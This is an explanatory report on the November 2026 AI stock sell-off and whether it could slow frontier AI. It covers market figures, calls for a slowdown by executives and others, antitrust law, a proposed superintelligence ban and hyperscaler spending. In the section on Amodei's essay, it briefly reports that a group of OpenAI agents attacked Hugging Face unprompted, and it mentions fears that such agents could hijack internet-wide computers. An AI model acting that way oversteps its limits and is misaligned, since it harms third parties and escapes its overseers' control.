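# Whether the November 2026 AI stock sell-off could slow frontier AI development

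## What happened in the markets after the midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the US Congress. Two days later, investors sold shares in companies tied to artificial intelligence, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Some of the winners had campaigned against new data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, and most press accounts linked the sell-off to the election. The Vatican, the UN, safety researchers and several heads of AI companies had already called for slower AI development, so commentators soon wondered whether the sell-off might slow it when those appeals had not.

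The question is whether a shock like this can slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies need compute, or processing capacity, to train models, run experiments and serve users. Compute is expensive, and share prices have some effect on who can raise the money for it, though the link is looser than the headlines suggest.

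### Who pays whom

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them. They rent much of their compute from companies that include hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data center owners, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and some of them also build frontier models. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Both buy processors from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and memory chips from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also need builders, electrical equipment and power.

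The people and businesses that use AI pay the developers, who pay the data center owners, who in turn pay the chipmakers and utilities. But hyperscalers are also the neoclouds' main customers, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Lenders and investors also put in large sums long before any user pays. And in some deals, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, which can make demand look stronger than it is.

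### From the October record to December

The sell-off began before the midterm votes were counted. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on October 6, but investor sentiment had turned within weeks. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (Khanna, 2026) described a month in which hyperscaler shares fell and the selling spread to chipmakers and cloud providers, as investors questioned whether AI revenue could ever justify a build-out that relied increasingly on debt and circular deals. On October 24, *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) reported that bets on AI bonds were unravelling along with the shares. Intel shares opened down more than 25% on October 30.

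Most shares rose on November 4, the day after the election. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies gained 3%, its best day after a midterm in 44 years. Rebecca Patterson, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026), attributes the gain to relief among investors who had guarded against a disputed result, and to a sharp fall in oil prices on hopes that a Democratic Congress would push to end the Iran war. But shares of the companies closest to data center construction plunged. Gioino reports that Vistra, which generates electricity, fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13%. Nvidia fell 3%, and some of the hyperscalers rose.

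Nearly everything connected with AI fell on November 5, but some stocks fell much more than others. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) gives the closing figures. The Philadelphia index of chip companies lost 12%, with AMD down 17% and Nvidia 9%. Nebius fell 15% and CoreWeave 10%. Three data center operators (Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN) each lost more than 14%. Microsoft lost 3.6%, and Amazon and Alphabet lost 2.2% each. The Nasdaq 100, which holds the biggest companies in the Nasdaq Composite, dropped 6.4%, or about $2.5 trillion. Other totals range from $2 trillion to $3 trillion, mostly because they were taken at a different time of day or cover more companies.

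South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% within minutes of opening the next morning, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, according to Park (2026), in *Black Friday*. The index closed down 6%. According to 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, this was Seoul's eleventh trading halt of the year, and the previous one had come in mid-October.

American shares recovered a little on November 6, but a worse week followed. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 10% in the five trading days to November 20, according to CadNews' *Wall Street Review* (2026). *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chip index fell 17.1%, its worst week since 2001. Two weeks later the Composite had regained most of its loss, but it fell another 2.4% on December 4.

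The index fell 5.5% in one day and 10% in one week, and had another bad Friday, but its closing levels do not show a collapse.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Against the record |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | about 27,600 | record |
| November 4 | about 25,700 | −7% |
| November 5 | 24,315 | −12% |
| November 6 | 24,579 | −11% |
| November 13 | about 25,100 | −9% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | −18% |
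| December 3 | 24,773 | −10% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | −12% |

The exact figures are either quoted from EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Composite Closes at 24,579.42 After a 1.09% Friday Gain* (2026) and Faisal and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) or calculated from them by reversing the day's change. The rounded figures are calculated from the reported percentages. A 10% weekly loss that ended at 22,618 must have started near 25,100, so the index had risen after November 5 before it fell. It then rose 9.5% between November 20 and December 3. On December 4, it closed only half a percent below its November 5 close.

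The Composite closed at about the same level on those two evenings and moved fairly little in between. It understates the swings in the companies that matter most here, because it includes thousands of firms that have little to do with AI. On November 5 the chip index fell more than twice as far as the Composite, and in the week to November 20 it fell about 1.7 times as far.

### Where the $2.5 trillion went

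The $2.5 trillion lost on November 5 was a fall in market value, not money taken out of data centers. A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. If a company has a million shares and the last one sold for $100, its market value is $100 million. If the next share sells for $90, its market value falls to $90 million, even if only that one share changed hands. The buyer pays the seller $90, and the company's own cash doesn't change.

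A company receives money for its shares when it first issues them. After that, investors trade them among themselves, so a hyperscaler that ordered chips in September still has them on order and still has the cash to pay for them. A lower share price affects how much the company could raise in future by selling new shares, how far it can use shares to pay staff or buy other firms, and how patient its shareholders will be with its spending. Market value reflects what investors expect, and on November 5 they lowered their expectations of AI companies.

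### How much of the fall belongs to the election

There is good evidence that the election caused the fall on November 5 itself. The companies whose shares fell most were those that sell to or operate new data centers, as one would expect if investors feared a construction slowdown. Amazon and Alphabet fell only slightly, and four of the eleven sectors of the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, were up during the day, which would be unlikely in a general panic.

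Control of Congress was probably a smaller part of the news for investors than the state and local results. Many investors had expected the congressional result, and on the day Fortune published Ma's article, it was also carrying a forecast that gave Democrats a 78% chance of taking the Senate. Voters in ten states had decided on local measures to restrict data centers, and by Patterson's account they backed nearly all of them. Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to suspend approvals for new data centers, won the governorship of Texas. In the Reuters report that The Straits Times carried, Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, said that the governors' races made a slower build-out "the real key theme". Local results take longer to assess than a Senate majority, which may explain why investors took two days to react, though the falls in Vistra and Vertiv suggest that specialists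 had assessed them by Wednesday.

The election does not explain the losses outside that week. By the evening of November 4, the Composite was already about 7% below its record. CoreWeave and Nebius each lost at least half their value between October 6 and November 5, which is too much for one or two bad days to explain. The big Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix were worth 54.6% less on the morning of November 6 than at their peak on June 25, according to Park's figures.

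Doubts about returns fit the longer decline better. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) leads with the election but also describes a rough year for technology shares, as investors questioned when the spending would pay off. Even on November 5, some of the bad news was about ordinary business. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% after weak earnings in the sector. Earlier gains also matter, because investors who have made a lot of money on a share have more to protect. Several analysts said they were not very surprised to see the hottest shares drop.

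The role of interest rates is harder to judge. US rates rose late in the summer, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) dates the financing worries about neoclouds to then. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of future profits. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now at a 4% rate and about $61 at 5%. AI companies promise most of their profits far in the future, so higher rates reduce their value more than a supermarket's. But rates cannot explain why the shares fell on that particular Thursday. By early Friday, Patterson notes, traders had cut the rate increases they expected through June 2027 by 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). That change alone should have helped the shares.

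She also says some sellers may have had no choice. Some funds promise three times the daily return of the chip index, which they achieve with borrowed money or its equivalent. If such a fund has $100 million from investors and $300 million of exposure to chip shares, it loses $36 million when the shares fall 12%. The remaining $64 million supports only $192 million of exposure, but the fund still holds $264 million, so it has to sell $72 million regardless of its managers' views on Texas. This kind of selling makes a bad day worse and then stops, usually within days or weeks. It may explain part of the November 5 fall, which is one reason to be careful about reading a precise forecast into the fall's size.

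The crisis at Nvidia began after the November 5 fall and so cannot have caused it. According to CadNews, a leadership shake-up involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped unsettle markets in the week to November 20. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20 after reports that US regulators were investigating its accounting (IANS, *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears*, 2026). They fell another 7.8% on December 4, when a report suggested that the company would miss a deadline for its quarterly accounts. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is large enough to drag an index down by itself, so a good part of the late-November plunge may reflect the company's own troubles more than concerns about AI.

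The December 4 drop had a second cause, which is probably more important for the future of AI spending. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave fell too. When the developer at the top of the chain of payments brings in less than it planned, investors mark down the companies that expected to be paid from the missing revenue.

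The Composite fell about 3,400 points between its record and December 4, including about 1,400 on November 5. Even if the election caused that day's entire loss, it would account for only about two fifths of the decline. This estimate is rough because it ignores the losses in particular shares on November 4 and treats the later swings as if they cancelled out. Still, the election seems to explain the fall in AI stocks on November 5 much better than it explains the autumn's decline as a whole.

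The disagreement over what caused the sell-off matters because each cause would affect AI development differently. If investors were right to fear voters, companies might be unable to get permission to build, but if the real problem is revenue and interest rates, they could get the permits and still fail to raise the money.

### What would count as slowing

"Slow" can mean that companies spend less, that the world ends up with less compute than it otherwise would have, or that the best AI systems improve more slowly. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though one kind of slowing doesn't reliably lead to the next.

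A company can cut its spending on chips and still end the year with more computing power. Suppose a company owns a million chips, buys 500,000 more in one year and buys 400,000 the next. At constant prices, its spending on chips falls 20% in the second year, but its stock grows from 1.5 million to 1.9 million. That is a rise of 27%, compared with 50% the year before. Capability depends even less directly on chip spending, because researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from less compute (algorithmic progress), and a developer short of chips can move some from serving customers to research.

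The shock could reach any of these by four routes. Most directly, shareholders who have lost money could press the largest companies to cut their capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Lenders could also charge more or refuse to lend. This would affect the neoclouds first, since the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on November 5. States, towns or Congress could limit construction, in which case the fall in share prices would be mostly a forecast of the slowdown rather than a cause of it. Finally, governments and AI companies could agree to go slower. A weaker industry might find that easier to accept, or might decide that it can no longer afford to.

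## The calls to slow AI, and whether the sell-off helps them

People were already calling for an agreed slowdown before the sell-off, but they disagreed about what it should involve. Some wanted to pause the most advanced work for a time, some wanted it to continue more slowly within limits, and some wanted outside testing, which might not delay it at all. Lower share prices could make one of these demands easier to meet and another harder.

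### What the callers wanted

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his announcement, which had drawn 172 million views on X.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months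 a similar group might be able to hijack computers across the entire internet.

Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models. It starts with outside evaluators, who would get much the same access as a developer's own employees and could check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei thinks the industry has to adopt the limits on pace together, with government support.

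Amodei argues that a slowdown would have done little good in 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Other company heads agreed within hours. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wrote on social media that the pace should be slower. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft and notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had taken the opposite side two days earlier. In Parekh's reading, the companies were offering to slow themselves and asking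 the government to enforce a slowdown for everyone. That is a large condition to attach to the offer, and a social media post commits the companies to very little.

Some critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of slowing AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to the industry policing itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown tends to favor whichever company is ahead, so the companies trailing Anthropic have reason to examine the terms of a slowdown carefully, even if Amodei is sincere.

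The United Nations made a less specific appeal, which AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported on September 14. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that the Security Council expected to discuss AI the following week. The US and China can each veto the Council's binding decisions, so it could not impose a slowdown that either opposed.

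Pope Leo XIV had written about AI in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* and had also spoken about a pause. In *Experts*, Christian (2026) interviewed two Catholic specialists in AI, who thought the executives' calls were worth heeding and said the Church was already helping to shape the debate. The Church can make a slowdown more respectable but cannot enforce one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked for much more. In September they introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

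Within three weeks of the executives' request for a slower pace, the White House chose a milder measure, a voluntary accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on September 29, and President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and leaves room for future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump wanted to build faster, and he also backed more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

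Amodei tried again in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside each company, along with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader control on the pace of development. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

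Many safety researchers no longer trust Anthropic to lead such an effort. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organizers objected to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Some signers want AI to develop faster, so signing the statement does not necessarily mean supporting a slowdown.

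| Who | What they want | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower improvement and outside checks, but no pause | Other developers take part, governments help, and talks with China follow |
| Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella | A slower pace | Rules that bind every company, in Parekh's reading |
| Signatories of the White House accord | Outside evaluation and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Sanders and Casar | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence | Federal law |

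No one listed in the table is asking for fewer data centers, except perhaps Sanders and Casar, whose pause would presumably reduce the need for them. The voters who restricted construction in November also had other complaints, and some may not care how fast the models improve. A town can stop a data center without slowing any particular model, and a developer could accept Amodei's speed limits and still fill all its data centers with chips that run models for customers.

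### How investors reacted in September

Investors had an early chance to react to these appeals on Monday, September 14, two days after Amodei published his essay. The Nasdaq 100 slid 1.2% in early trading to a six-week low, according to Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026). Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International. The wider market barely moved. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) put the Nasdaq's loss at 147 points, about a tenth of what it lost on November 5.

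Shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose that day. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* (2026) lists Microsoft among the hyperscalers that gained. Although Microsoft also sells AI, the rise makes sense if investors thought competition was making hyperscalers spend more than they wanted.

Suppose two cloud companies each take in $100 billion in cash from operations and spend $80 billion on data centers, leaving each with $20 billion. If only one cuts its spending to $60 billion, it keeps an extra $20 billion this year but may lose customers to the other. If both cut, each keeps the extra money without that risk, and their suppliers lose $40 billion in sales. On this view, an agreed slowdown moves money from chipmakers to cloud companies, at least until the cloud companies run short of computing capacity they could have sold.

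The executives' positions fit this pattern. Nadella, whose company buys the chips, supported a slower pace, while Huang, whose company sells them, did not. This is only suggestive, because both may have other reasons for their views and one day of share prices is weak evidence. Investors might have moved money out of chip shares that had risen a lot and into larger, steadier companies.

Investors also got over the news quickly. The Nasdaq Composite closed at its record on October 6, about three weeks after the chiefs of most leading developers had said that AI should slow down. That record would be hard to explain if investors had expected those companies to build much less. They probably expected no slowdown, or thought that slower improvement would still leave plenty of business.

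November 4 looked a little like September 14, with Nvidia down and some hyperscalers up, but on November 5 the hyperscalers fell too. The kind of restriction may explain the difference. Under an agreement between companies, a hyperscaler could choose which projects to drop and would know that its competitors were dropping some too. A state moratorium, or temporary ban, might stop a project after the hyperscaler had bought land and ordered equipment, while a rival in the next state carried on. If so, hyperscalers have reason to prefer a negotiated slowdown to one that local voters impose, and the election may have strengthened that preference.

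### What commentators linked to the election

After the midterms, journalists quickly connected the sell-off with slower AI development, mostly to explain why shares had fallen. Hindustan Times' *How Democrats' US midterm victory triggered a global tech stock rout* (2026) cites fears that a stronger Democratic Party would bring tighter scrutiny of AI. IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) points to proposed restrictions on AI infrastructure.

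In these accounts, an expected slowdown lowers share prices. The claim that lower share prices would then cause a slowdown needs separate evidence. Sunny K S (2026), in *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100*, comes closer to this second claim by asking who can slow construction, who pays for delays and how long investors can wait. If investors lose patience with delays, a restriction in a few states could lead them to withdraw money from projects elsewhere. That is plausible, but the slowdown would come through financing and wouldn't require any agreement.

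The people calling for a slowdown do not seem to have used the market as an argument. In the November essay, Amodei argues for slowing down on the ground that AI is overtaking human abilities in one field after another. He dated it only by month, so he may have finished it before the sell-off. The Center for AI Safety published its statement nearly two weeks after November 5, and in it criticized Anthropic's conduct. This is not very surprising, since someone who believes that AI could escape human control has a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on Nvidia's share price.

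### Whether a poorer industry would agree to slow down

A sell-off could still help these people even if they never mention it. Money buys political influence, and Amodei has said that even slight restrictions put "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. There is now less of that capital. But the remaining investors still want the companies to grow, perhaps more urgently after losing money. Companies also pay lobbyists out of cash, which a lower share price doesn't reduce. The industry's election defeat probably hurt its influence more than the sell-off did.

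Waiting may also cost less than it did before the sell-off. Companies race partly because they expect a large prize for being first. If a one-year delay forfeits a tenth of the prize, it costs $100 billion when the prize is worth $1 trillion, but $50 billion when the prize is worth $500 billion. A company with less at stake has less reason to break an agreement to slow down. This effect is strongest for companies with plenty of cash. A developer or neocloud with large debts must keep paying interest during the delay and may soon need a better product to bring in revenue. OpenAI, whose revenue has been flat since September, might find a delay harder to bear now than during the boom.

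Companies that have to cut spending anyway might be happy to sign an agreement to cut it. The agreement would be easy to get but would change little at first, because the companies would already be slowing down. It would matter later, when money was plentiful again and the agreement stopped them from speeding up. It would need real enforcement by then, and the companies that signed because they were short of money would be the first to want out.

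The new Congress is a better reason to expect action. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and many of them campaigned on restraining the industry. But voters gave them those seats, and they would hold the same ones even if the Nasdaq had risen 5.5% on November 5.

But governments dislike falling markets. AFP's *An AI reckoning?* (2026) describes AI as one of the main sources of US growth and warns that further declines would have wide-ranging economic consequences. Two months earlier, AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) had attributed the past year's gains in share prices mainly to optimism about AI. A politician who proposes to slow AI during a boom can say that the country can afford it, but after a crash, opponents will blame the proposal for the losses and ask for it to be dropped.

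Trump has changed course under market pressure before. In April 2025 he announced sweeping tariffs, markets plunged, and a week later he suspended most of them for 90 days. If officials respond to the fall in AI shares in the same way, they could soften the expected restrictions that led investors to sell, and the industry would carry on building. State governors have less reason to care about the Nasdaq, though those whose budgets depend on taxes from investment gains may come to care.

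Basu reports that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. But according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. So the government can stop a frontier product quickly when it sees a reason to, and it did so while the industry was still booming. It has shown no interest, however, in a general limit on how fast models improve.

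Rivalry with China makes such a limit even harder to achieve. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and he welcomes the two governments' agreement to set up an incident hotline. A shared speed limit would require much more than a hotline, because each side would have to check what the other was training, and neither has much experience doing this. A sell-off that hits American companies also makes their lead look less secure, which strengthens the argument against waiting.

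When Trump's accord appeared, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Basu reports that Altman had put off OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". His reason implies that public shareholders would make those decisions harder. American law does not force directors to chase every short-term profit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' financial interests. But shareholders can sell, and a board whose share price has just fallen will find it harder to tell them that the next model will be late.

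The sell-off also does nothing to advance the work Amodei wants extra time for. A company that slows down because it has run out of money may cut its alignment team along with its chip orders, and it has no particular reason to give evaluators access. Overall, the fall in share prices probably makes an agreed slowdown slightly less likely while Trump is in office, but the election that helped cause the fall makes a slowdown more likely after he leaves.

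### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Even if companies wanted to slow down together, an agreement to do so could violate US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make deals that unreasonably restrain trade. Deals to limit output are a classic case because competitors can gain when they all build less, as both cloud companies would in the example above. A court could see an agreement to delay better models for safety as much like an agreement to sell customers worse ones for longer.

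On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

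The subscribers may struggle to prove their case because they have to show that the companies made an agreement. Similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one, especially if none of their companies then slowed down. Public statements alone are fairly safe legally, but they don't slow development. The suit can still discourage cooperation, because lawyers will warn executives not to discuss release dates or the size of training runs with competitors.

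A crash makes the antitrust problem worse, because a joint decision to build less looks more like an attempt to protect profits when profits are under pressure. Hard times are not a legal defense. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price during the Depression, and it rejected their defense that they were only curing ruinous competition.

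Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and obeying a federal limit on the pace of AI development is not a conspiracy. Regulators could also explain in advance what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. The guidance would make it easier for companies to share test results or give the same evaluators access, but it is much less likely to cover an agreement on how fast to build.

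### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Casar would go further than any company has asked. It would pause advanced development, outlaw superintelligence, ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor list matters most in practice. A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, since developers could reach superintelligence before anyone had measured it. The sponsors are trying to stop them earlier, but the list may also ban ordinary products. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that it would.

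The bill has very little chance of passing in its present form. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Most legislation then needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president could still veto it. Democrats who want to restrict data centers in their own states may also hesitate to pause the whole technology, particularly if their constituents' savings have just lost value. But in early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

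Casar has moved to a more defensible position. Reason reports that in November he named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This overlaps with Amodei's proposal for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is unusual for a sponsor of the bill the industry fears most to share a concern with the head of a leading developer, though they could still disagree about almost every detail. AI already does part of the work of building new AI, so a law would have to specify how much to allow, and inspectors would need a way to measure it inside the companies.

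Such a law would at least be easier to defend in a weak market. It would limit how developers do research but leave them free to build data centers and sell their existing products, so chipmakers and construction companies would have less reason to fight it than to fight a general pause. But it would do little for voters who object to data centers near their homes.

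## Whether falling share prices make the largest companies spend less

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centers and chips, so even a modest cut would have a large effect on the industry. Any of their boards could cut next year's spending at its next meeting. But economists have mostly found that a fall in share prices affects companies' investment less than people expect, except at companies that need to sell new shares.

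### How a share price can affect investment

A fall in a company's share price most directly reduces how much it raises from each new share it sells. Suppose a company has a billion shares at $20 each and needs $5 billion. It must sell 250 million new shares, which leaves the existing owners with 80% of the company. If the price halves, it must sell 500 million, and they keep only 67%. If their stake would shrink too much, the owners would rather the company didn't build. The same fall hurts the owners of a very large company much less. If a company with ten billion shares at $200 each needs $50 billion, its existing owners keep about 98% at the old price and 95% at half the price.

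Executives may also treat the share price as investors' judgment of their plans. Investors might know something about future demand for AI that executives don't, so a fall is a reason to review those plans. But executives can decide that investors are wrong. Alphabet's shares fell in July when it raised its spending forecast, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the plan as a long-term decision, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026).

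A lower share price also makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares. Alphabet's share-based pay came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter. If its shares lost a fifth of their value and it made up the difference in cash, it would spend about $1.7 billion more a quarter, or 3% of its capital spending. That is a noticeable expense, but too small to make a company cancel a data center.

Shareholders can also press for cuts, and Meta reduced its spending after they did. In October 2022, when Meta's shares had lost about two thirds of their value, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking it to cut capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. Meta at first forecast higher spending, and its shares fell by almost a quarter in a day. By February 2023 it had lowered its forecast for that year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, and it spent about $28 billion, less than the year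 before. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders could not have forced him to make the cut. Meta's revenue was also shrinking at the time, and he might have cut spending even if the shares had held up.

### What economists have found

Bad business news can lower both share prices and investment, so the two often fall together even if neither causes the other. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1990) found that American companies' share prices helped only a little to predict their investment after accounting for growth in sales and cash flow.

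Olivier Blanchard, Changyong Rhee and Lawrence Summers (1993) reached a similar result in *The Stock Market, Profit, and Investment*, using American data going back to 1900. They compared companies' market value with the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment, and separated the changes that profits could explain from those that came from investors valuing the same profits more or less highly. Investment followed profits much more closely than it followed these shifts in valuation. The crash of October 1987 fits this pattern, since business investment still grew in 1988 after American shares had lost more than a fifth of their value in one day.

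In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler tested whether share prices affect investment more at companies that have to sell shares to fund it. They reasoned that a company with plenty of cash can ignore a share price it thinks is too low. They ranked companies by signs that they depended on selling shares, including low cash flow, little cash in the bank and heavy debt. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

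Until recently the hyperscalers could ignore the market, because they paid for their data centers out of profits and used spare cash to buy back their own shares. In 2026, however, several of them stopped generating spare cash.

### Where this year's money comes from

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined planned spending of four hyperscalers and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at as much as $828 billion. Four of the five had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations.

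| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

Oracle is missing from this list. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports projected spending of nearly $800 billion for the five hyperscalers including Oracle, which implies somewhat under $60 billion for Oracle. Oracle's free cash flow was already negative in its 2025 fiscal year.

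Alphabet and Meta have both turned to selling shares to raise money. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in equity in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). On October 26 Meta announced that it would raise up to $95 billion. It offered about $35 billion immediately, made up of $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that later convert into common stock (TechSpot, 2026, *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending*). The other $60 billion or so is to come from a new class of nonvoting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). If Meta had not sold those before November 5, it may have to accept a lower price for them. Because buyers of the new class get no vote, the sale will not weaken Zuckerberg's control over how Meta spends the money.

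These two companies now look more like the ones whose investment follows their share price, but they are still far from depending on it. Alphabet's free cash flow over the twelve months to September, for example, was still positive, at $19.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Adding back its capital spending of about $160 billion gives about $180 billion of cash from operations. That cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. If it grows as much again, it will reach a little over $200 billion in 2027, which is about the same as Alphabet's capital spending this year.

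So without any outside funding, Alphabet could probably keep its spending at the 2026 level, but it would fall roughly $100 billion short of the $300 billion that Gerut says people expect for 2027. Losing all outside funding is an extreme case, since Alphabet is very profitable and could borrow a good deal before it had to sell more shares.

The third-quarter deficit makes Alphabet look somewhat worse than it is. Inventory, taxes, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. The fourth quarter will be harder, because Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion to meet its plan for the year, up from $51.4 billion in the third quarter.

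### What the companies can still cancel

By late October, the five hyperscalers had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years, energy contracts and some items that have nothing to do with AI. It also combines commitments that a company cannot escape with orders that it could probably delay, so it does not guarantee several more years of construction.

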